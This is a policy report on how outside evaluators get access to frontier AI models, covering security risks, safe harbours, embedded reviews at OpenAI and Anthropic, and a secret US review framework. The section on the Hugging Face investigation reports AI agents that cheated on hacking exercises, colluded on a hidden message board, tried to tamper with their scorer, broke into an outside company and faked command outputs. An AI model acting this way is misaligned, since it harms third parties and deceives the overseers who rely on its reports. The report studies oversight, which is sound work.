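Government testers have often had the best access of this kind. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards and explained how the safeguards work and where they are weak. Non-profit evaluators have sometimes received models without refusal training, but most outsiders have had only the product with all its safeguards on.

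### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to give every reviewer this much access. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall the copy. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) cite the case of LLaMA in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for RUSI. Meta gave LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

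Even limited access can reveal trade secrets. Researchers have used word probabilities to work out details of a closed model's architecture. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek sent large numbers of ordinary queries to OpenAI's models and trained its own models on the answers. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

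A reviewer's own files can also be dangerous. An attacker could use a record of successful jailbreaks or a transcript of a model's best advice on a pathogen. Even an evaluator's answer key may contain information that nobody should publish. An attacker who can't break into the developer's systems may still be able to steal an evaluator's password or use an account that someone forgot to close. Evaluators can also lose control of what they are testing, as UK AISI did when its agents acted against real people.

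Of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe, only the LLaMA leak clearly began with research access. The others involved employees, contractors, customers or criminals with no part in an evaluation. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence that deep access is safe, because so few evaluators have had it. The analogy with financial auditors, who routinely handle secrets, also has limits, because leaked weights could put everyone else at risk, whereas leaked accounts may cost a company a great deal of money.

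Still, the LLaMA case is mainly an argument against handing out copies of a model. A developer can remove the simplest route to theft by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting reviewers examine the model through a controlled interface. Charnock and colleagues think such tools could make deep access safe enough, but acknowledge that the tools need to become more efficient for large models. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried such a tool with Anthropic and UK AISI, using secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer that keep each side's secrets from the other. So far the partners have used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

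### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues based their study on individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. The 39 experts who contributed included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. The study covers closed models and non-government evaluators. Google, which decides how much access to give to its own models, helped pay for this study of the dangers of access. Hurel and colleagues nonetheless reject blanket restrictions and want protections that fit each kind of access.

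Their main tool is a matrix with kinds of access down the side and security risks across the top. These are some of its ratings, with a dash where they saw no particular link:

| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure | Access left open too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
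| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |

To use the matrix, a developer finds the row for the access a reviewer has requested and concentrates on the risks rated highest. If the reviewer wants to read test results, the developer guards against accidental exposure. If the reviewer wants to fine-tune the model, the developer provides a separate copy, so that no change reaches the version customers use, and closes the reviewer's account on time.

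A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that it is likely or would do great damage. This is why queries rate high for jailbreaks even though Hurel and colleagues consider them one of the safer kinds of access overall. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a released model, so a reviewer adds to that risk mainly by handling early or unfiltered versions. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, so a developer shouldn't add them up as if they were measurements.

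The proposed technical protections include secure enclaves, systems from which nobody can export files, hardware security keys and passwords that expire automatically. Procedural protections include screening staff, logging sessions and checking that accounts close when the review ends. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data, report breaches and tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical protection, and the developer and evaluators jointly responsible for most of the others.

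Some of these protections conflict with good testing. To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues want developers to log sessions and review patterns in the queries. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop the developer from observing the tests, because a company that knows the questions can prepare its next model for them. A neutral host could address both concerns by keeping the logs and showing them to the developer only when there are signs of theft, but both sides would have to trust the host.

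### A safe harbour for good-faith research

The researchers who signed the 2024 open letter wanted a safe harbour for people who test models through ordinary accounts. Someone who tries to jailbreak a model to report the weakness may look exactly like someone who wants to exploit it, and the company may close the account or sue.

A safe harbour would protect such people if they followed certain rules. In the version that Brundage and colleagues propose, researchers would work under published rules of engagement and responsibly disclose what they find. They could not copy or misuse sensitive information, or break other laws. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over the testing and from losing their accounts. In a dispute, the researcher would have to show that they had met the conditions.

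Auditors with formal access also face legal risk. If an honest report lowers a developer's share price, the auditor could be sued for far more than its fee. Auditors might therefore turn down the riskiest models, which most need examination. Brundage and colleagues favour carefully limited legal protection here too, but they warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm that the audit should have prevented.

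The main objection is that bad actors could claim to be researchers. The conditions partly address this, but registering researchers before they start would help more, because a company could then compare suspicious activity with a plan it had already seen. Registration would also help honest researchers. A small group may be unable to afford a lawsuit even if it would win, so it may not feel confident enough to start if it can prove its right to do the research only afterwards.

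Without waiting for a law, AI companies could publish testing permissions, open a channel for reports and promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who find security flaws. But a safe harbour protects testers without giving them access to unreleased models, so it would help more with checks after release than with pre-release review.

### Could a small policy organisation qualify?

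A think tank with fifteen staff, one of them an engineer, could manage security keys, staff training and a confidentiality agreement. If the developer hosts the tests and provides the technical controls, as Hurel and colleagues suggest, the think tank doesn't need its own secure data centre. It would still have to pass a security assessment, screen its staff and protect any transcripts it kept. It could leave the transcripts on the developer's system instead, but it would then rely on the developer to preserve its evidence.

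Money and skills are bigger obstacles. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level costs between $300,000 and $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. One engineer could run a few dozen well-chosen tests, but could not complete 3,000 long runs or seriously examine the model's internals.

The think tank might do better to ask for documents. An analyst who knows how weapons programmes fail could spend a week in a developer's offices, reading the unredacted threat model and internal test results on a company laptop. This would need no computing budget and leave no sensitive files in the think tank's office. Companies already use similar arrangements, known as clean rooms, to examine each other's secrets before a merger. The analyst could check whether the company's assumptions about attackers make sense, which is where policy experts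 have most to offer the review. However, the developer would choose the documents, and a confidentiality agreement might stop her from publishing her most important finding.

A shared facility would make technical testing more feasible. If ten organisations split the cost of a $600,000 audit, each would pay $60,000. Permanent engineers could run the tests and manage security, while the member organisations proposed threat models and interpreted the results. Regulators already run test environments for food, medical devices and car emissions. The facility could also serve as the neutral host, keeping the test questions from the developer and the developer's secrets from the members.

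A shared facility that held several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target, and one breach could end access for every member. Ten organisations that depend on the same engineers would also miss the same problems. The facility would need to keep each developer's material separate. Someone other than the developers would have to pay for it, or the developers could threaten its funding after a critical report.

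Without such a facility, a small organisation's best route to technical access is probably to join a team led by an established evaluator. Brundage and colleagues expect one lead auditor to take responsibility for each audit and bring in specialists, including civil-society experts. The think tank could then contribute a threat model without having to keep an unreleased model secure. It should agree with the lead auditor in advance on whether it may publish a dissent, since the lead auditor will want to keep its own access to the next model.

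## Whether reviewers working inside a company are independent

An evaluator who works in a developer's office can read records that outsiders never see. But she is there by invitation, often on the company's own laptop, and the company may have a say in what she publishes. How far her report deserves more trust than the company's own depends on five questions:

1. Who pays the reviewer?
2. Who decides what the reviewer may investigate?
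3. Who controls which records, models and staff the reviewer sees?
4. Who can change or block the report?
5. Does the reviewer hope for more work from the company, or for a job there?

A reviewer can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Most of the GPT-4 testers took money from OpenAI and still spoke freely to a newspaper. METR takes no money from developers, but it can't examine an unreleased model unless a developer gives it access. Combining the answers into a score would be misleading, because one bad answer can cancel several good ones. For example, a reviewer who may publish anything but has seen only what the company selected can at best report honestly on that selection.

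### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed three outsiders to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the team talked to staff and received datasets that included about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, with their raw chain of thought.

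OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes to work on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model proves it succeeded by producing a secret string called a flag. On 8 July one agent, which had concluded that it couldn't solve its exercise legitimately, set up a message board in an internal software store that other agents could reach. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. They soon worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them cheat on any exercise, but they wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail any agent that had obviously cheated. About 1,200 agents used the board that week, and many of their joint projects aimed to make the cheating look legitimate.

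The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. One agent found login credentials for the site and designed a malicious dataset that made the server return unrelated files. About 700 agents joined in. In their chain of thought, the most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Agents faked the output of a command in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the fakes the investigators saw were all tests and easy to notice. The investigators rarely found signs that the agents wanted to deceive people.

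None of this flatters OpenAI, and METR published it about six weeks after the attack. The investigation does fairly well on the first of the five questions because the team took no payment. The team used about $400,000 worth of AI processing at OpenAI's expense, according to readers who discussed the full report on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. METR could probably have paid for that itself, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But only OpenAI can provide its internal transcripts, so its control over access gives it more influence over METR than its money does.

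The scope was much narrower than METR wanted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had shortly before called for investigations into the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. It left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into the company's systems, and how good its planned remedies were. Yet OpenAI itself disclosed at the Black Hat security conference that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems had continued after 13 July.

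The investigators also couldn't test what had caused the behaviour. They estimated that 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so impossible exercises may have pushed the agents towards cheating. To test this, they would have needed to rerun the model on solvable exercises and see whether it still cheated, but they couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

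The team also had little time. OpenAI at first planned for two days on its premises, then invited the team back twice, for a total of six days. Even if all three people attended every day, each would have had to read more than 70 transcripts a day. They relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, its write-up did not make clear that an agent had given malicious code an innocent description. METR saw no evidence that the omission was deliberate. Still, the team was depending on OpenAI's model to interpret evidence about OpenAI's models, and it would have been useful to check the results with another developer's model.

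The evidence on publication is mixed. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the investigators' statement that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. But RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters report, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information. The researchers maintained that the main conclusions had not changed. If this account is right, the changes of emphasis matter more than the redactions because, unlike some redactions, they leave no visible gap.

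One LessWrong reader argued that the report should not be called independent in any sense, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. That description of the arrangement is close to the truth, but it is a less convincing reason to discount the findings. OpenAI had an incentive to remove embarrassing findings, so those that remain are credible. The reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people deserves more caution, because it comes from one week that OpenAI chose.

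A second exercise at OpenAI overlapped with this one. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers described having "a deep level of access" to internal code and documents, and they could speak to some technical staff. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The researchers had agreed not to independently disclose those redactions. The deeper access came with weaker publication rights, and a reader of the summary can't tell how much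 is missing.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI. The first step of his plan was to admit outside evaluators, and he wanted them to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would follow and give evaluators "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

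The negotiations that followed were harder than the pledges suggested. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). By 8 October, Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, and that it reserved a right of approval only for new ones. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports and said that it normally redacts confidential information.

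The companies worried most that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. A description of how a model was trained may be both commercially valuable and essential to judging its risks. Leaks are a realistic concern. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

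Some of the proposed remedies would have caused problems of their own, however. One was to have company staff watch the evaluators as they worked. Employees with doubts about a safety test are unlikely to raise them with an evaluator while a colleague is watching. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a second one at the same time. That would reduce leaks, but it would also make evaluators' livelihoods depend on a single developer and prevent them from comparing companies' practices.

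More than 200 researchers asked in an open letter for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation. The White House Accord, which both companies signed in late September, provides for independent assessments but does not specify how they should work. The companies therefore had to settle the terms with each evaluator separately, and they also chose the evaluators.

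### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They may assess the company's risks, incidents and safety practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR needs no prior approval to publish. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text.

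This arrangement comes closest, of those discussed here, to what the two chief executives promised. Individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as UK AISI fund METR, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, so Anthropic can't punish a critical report by cutting METR's budget. The review covers Anthropic's conduct as well as its models. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

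The access excludes customer data and legally privileged material, which is hard to object to. It also excludes model architecture, the basic design of the network, and this could matter because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anyone who monitors the written reasoning would then see less. Anthropic says it worries that METR's staff may also work for other developers. It says it generally tries to share details of the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR has tried to limit the danger by separating its teams, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

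Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator or send it away after a harsh report, whereas Anthropic chose METR and the arrangement depends on a voluntary pledge.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic is building a three-tier system for evaluators, and METR is in the third tier. Evaluators in the second tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the first do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the first tier, even though it had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. For now, SecureBio does not have the promise of publication "without editorial control" that METR has, but Anthropic has said it will consider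 giving SecureBio more access and freer publication after the current review.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together, according to Tom's Hardware. Faculty's staff may do honest work, but a damaging report would hurt their parent company's business partner. Even if the arrangement technically meets Anthropic's criteria, Faculty is in a much weaker position to criticise Anthropic than METR is.

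### OpenAI's November pilots

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz collected the main terms from the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI must confirm what staff say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
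| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks | The assessment covers one training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

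METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments at OpenAI, as at Anthropic, although it does accept access and tokens. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with the tools and computing power for their tests. Goodfire is the hardest to regard as an outside check. It sells a platform for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use it to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but auditors rarely examine a company that recently considered buying them. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent assessment of them.

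OpenAI made the final decision on scope. It acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment that METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. The assignment covers one training run, within which METR sets its own priorities and may search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. With the same staff and donors, METR can examine Anthropic's incidents and its safety practices in general. To judge how independent a METR report is, an outsider therefore has to check the terms of that particular review.

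None of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. Transluce may come closest, because it plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027 that would cover how test results inform the decision to release a model.

Apollo's assignment is the most ambitious. Six people will spend four months on it, or about 500 working days if they all work full-time, compared with at most 18 on site for the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The claim about internal use is hard to confirm because evidence of an attempt may be in records Apollo never sees. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI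 limits Apollo to agreed models, periods and questions, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. If Apollo finds no attempts in the records it is shown, that will therefore not establish that none occurred.

Apollo won some protection against selective censorship. It will publish two reports that set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the summer's monitoring review, in which the researchers couldn't independently disclose redactions. But many embarrassing facts are also confidential. If OpenAI removes the logs behind a finding on grounds of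 intellectual property, readers will have to trust the finding without seeing that evidence.

The fifth question, about future work, applies to all four. These are pilots, and OpenAI has promised further engagements. METR and OpenAI have agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring only in outline, and Transluce and OpenAI so far only intend to do a follow-up. Both reviewers may have to write their first reports while OpenAI is still deciding how much they will see next time. METR depends on such decisions more than most reviewers do. It lists nine capability evaluations of OpenAI models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, and calls each one a partnership. It was able to evaluate DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement because anyone can download them.

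There is little sign so far that this dependence has made METR timid. It reported the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and the faked command outputs, and was still invited back. But the public can't see criticisms an evaluator decided not to make. Long agreements signed before the first report comes out would reduce the pressure, as would a rule barring assessors from taking a job at a company for a year or two after assessing it.

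### Interviews and the three dismissals

Talking to a company's engineers can reveal things its documents leave out, such as which test everybody distrusts. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made this point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, saying that employees "help you find your blind spots". She complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

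Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. For instance, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

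There is a decent argument for this rule, since employees can be wrong and a rumour in an official report is hard to correct. But OpenAI would learn which facts Apollo was pursuing and might work out who had mentioned them. Readers told only that OpenAI declined to confirm something also can't tell whether it was trivial or scandalous.

Recent dismissals at OpenAI give employees a reason to be careful. Around the beginning of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In a post included in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was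 my job". Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, but he denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI, however, said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their open letter. It said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The company also said that it remained committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising the contracts. Financial Express printed the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

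Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the public evidence. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the letter acknowledges Balesni shared materials with people outside the company, but says he took care to remove sensitive details first. That fits either side's account, since he and the company may have disagreed about what counted as sensitive. A developer has to be able to dismiss people who leak, but the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. If they don't know what the three did wrong, the safe course is to tell an assessor as little as possible. OpenAI could repair some of the damage by publishing a rule on what staff may say to assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

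METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. Under OpenAI's terms for Apollo, employees who aren't on the approved list can't give private interviews. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk, but nobody knows yet whether they will say anything that embarrasses the company.

After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's promise of employee-like access now looked like "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

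Both sides have a point. Apollo's access is much deeper than outsiders usually get before a release, and a pilot is a reasonable way to find out which safeguards against leaks work. The lack of a standard is a weaker excuse, because Altman had already set the standard of "employee-like" access. Reviewers who can't use the company's messaging system and need permission to talk to most colleagues hardly have that. Anthropic, a competitor with similar secrets, had also accepted broader terms a month earlier. Mowshowitz and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin both considered the four collaborations worthwhile as a first step. A good test of OpenAI's sincerity will be whether Transluce gets its second assessment in 2027 and whether METR's next one is as broad as METR wants.

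### Which reviews cover national security

All four of OpenAI's pilots are about alignment and the safeguards meant to catch a model that misbehaves. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the assessors' tasks, and none of them is to measure how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The pilots are relevant to loss of control, and the Hugging Face attack shows that a misaligned agent can be a cybersecurity threat. But a defence official couldn't learn from them whether Astra gives a hostile state a new capability.

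METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report with a similar focus, one in October on misalignment in high-stakes settings and one in November on the automation of AI research. Faculty's planned work for Anthropic includes adversarial testing, which might extend to misuse, but the two companies had not settled the details in October.

SecureBio is the clearest remaining case of a public-interest reviewer with an inside role on a weapons question. It is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report under the lowest of the three tiers, with a narrow scope and no right to publish without permission. A careless sentence in such a review could help someone make a weapon, which justifies checking it before publication and removing hazardous details, but not a veto over its conclusion. Anthropic's second tier would already allow the company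 to redact those details while leaving SecureBio free to publish its conclusion and to object in public if the redactions went too far.

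## Classified government review and who is left out

METR, SecureBio and the other outside assessors need a developer's invitation to review a model. In June 2026 the US government set up its own review, which can draw on classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work. No public-interest reviewer appears to take part in it, and the White House keeps the review's rules secret.

### The text of the order

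EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, devotes little more than a page to frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers, build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide how high a model must score to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA Director makes that determination after consulting other officials.

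Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then help choose the trusted partners that receive the model next. Under the order, those partners are meant to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. The 30 days come before release to the partners, and the order sets no length for the partners' turn, so a developer that follows the whole procedure could wait well over a month before selling its model to the public.

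The benchmark covers only hacking. As the order is worded, a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into networks would not be covered. CAISI tests for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but its parent department, Commerce, has only a consulting role under the order.

The only mention of independent researchers is a provision that the agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The NSA could therefore show its results to METR or a university, but it isn't required to.

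The order says it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, replied that the designation itself isn't voluntary. According to Breaking Defense (2026), he complained that the NSA uses a benchmark developers "can't see or contest" to decide on the designation, though he accepted that they can refuse to give access. His complaint matters less for unreleased models, because the NSA can hardly test a model that the developer hasn't shared. The order also attaches no penalty to the designation.

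Other government powers may still make it hard for companies to refuse. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the programme is "voluntary" in name only. A company that has just seen a competitor lose its best product is hardly free to refuse. But one use of a separate power doesn't show how the government would treat a company that declined to take part, and no company appears to have done so.

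### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had met its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the document with a larger group of companies. *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Microsoft among them, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds Nvidia. The companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). None of these reports mentions a civil-society group or an independent evaluator taking part.

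The public knows the document's contents mainly from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it describes a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies would take part.

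If this account is accurate, the phrase "national security risks" lets officials consider risks other than hacking. That would help them respond to a danger nobody foresaw in June, but it would also make it harder for a developer to know whether its next model is covered.

Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the one they plan to release. The government would then test nearly the same model that customers get, but it would find serious faults only when the developer has little time left to fix them. The GPT-4o testers, by contrast, saw successive versions over almost four months.

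The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is odd on security grounds because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, which makes review before release more important for open models than for closed ones. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering whether to include open models.

The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare, described it as unreleased on 13 October. On 30 October the government refused to release it, and it appears to have stayed secret through the first days of December. When officials met six AI companies on 3 December, they set dates for the separate White House Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers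 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, but doesn't mention the framework.

### How companies become trusted partners

The October refusal came with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that 28 of the 30 records are messages in which the government told AI companies which trusted partners it had cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than a month before the framework was finished.

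The government says it is withholding the messages because the partners come from confidential customer lists that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, received for national security purposes. If so, organizations usually become trusted partners by first being customers. That would leave out a non-profit evaluator that buys little from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as many of the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that other parts of the order are meant to help.

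Starting with customers has practical advantages, since the developer already knows them, has contracts with them and can give them access quickly. But in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) counted roughly 100 organisations with access in August and found no published criteria for joining them. She warned that researchers, smaller firms and civil society would "never have the standing to negotiate" their way in.

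Secret criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but argues that outsiders would have no way to find out under the present arrangement.

### The argument for secrecy

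The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a strong argument for keeping the test questions secret. As with SecureBio's private tests, a developer that knew the questions could train its model on them, in this case to fail and avoid the designation. A hacking benchmark written by the NSA could also show foreign governments which techniques the agency knows and which American systems it considers weak.

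Most critics accept this. One of them, Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, suggested that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark. But he told The Daily Signal that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works".

De Mooy suggests that the US government could publish the kinds of AI capability that trigger a review and keep the tests secret, as it has done in export control. For decades it has published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, so that companies could work out whether they needed a licence, but it has kept its methods of assessment classified.

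The comparison is weaker than it first appears because a developer can't be sure how well a model will hack until it has trained and tested it, whereas anyone can count the bits in a key. The nearest equivalent to key length is the computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and several American proposals use 10²⁶. De Mooy concedes that developers can stay just under a threshold, and that cheap additional training can make a model more dangerous without crossing it. She would therefore use computing power only to decide which models get a closer look.

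A public description of dangerous capabilities doesn't have that problem, and developers already publish them. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability describes what kind of model would qualify without revealing the tests. The government has some experience with making part of an evaluation public and keeping the rest secret. In July NIST began a public programme that tests models on data it keeps hidden, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

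The case for hiding time limits and outcomes is even weaker. An attacker would probably gain little from learning that a review took 22 days. News that the government had restricted a model might encourage a foreign intelligence service to steal it, but similar information is already public. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level, and UK AISI publishes how often models take over its simulated networks.

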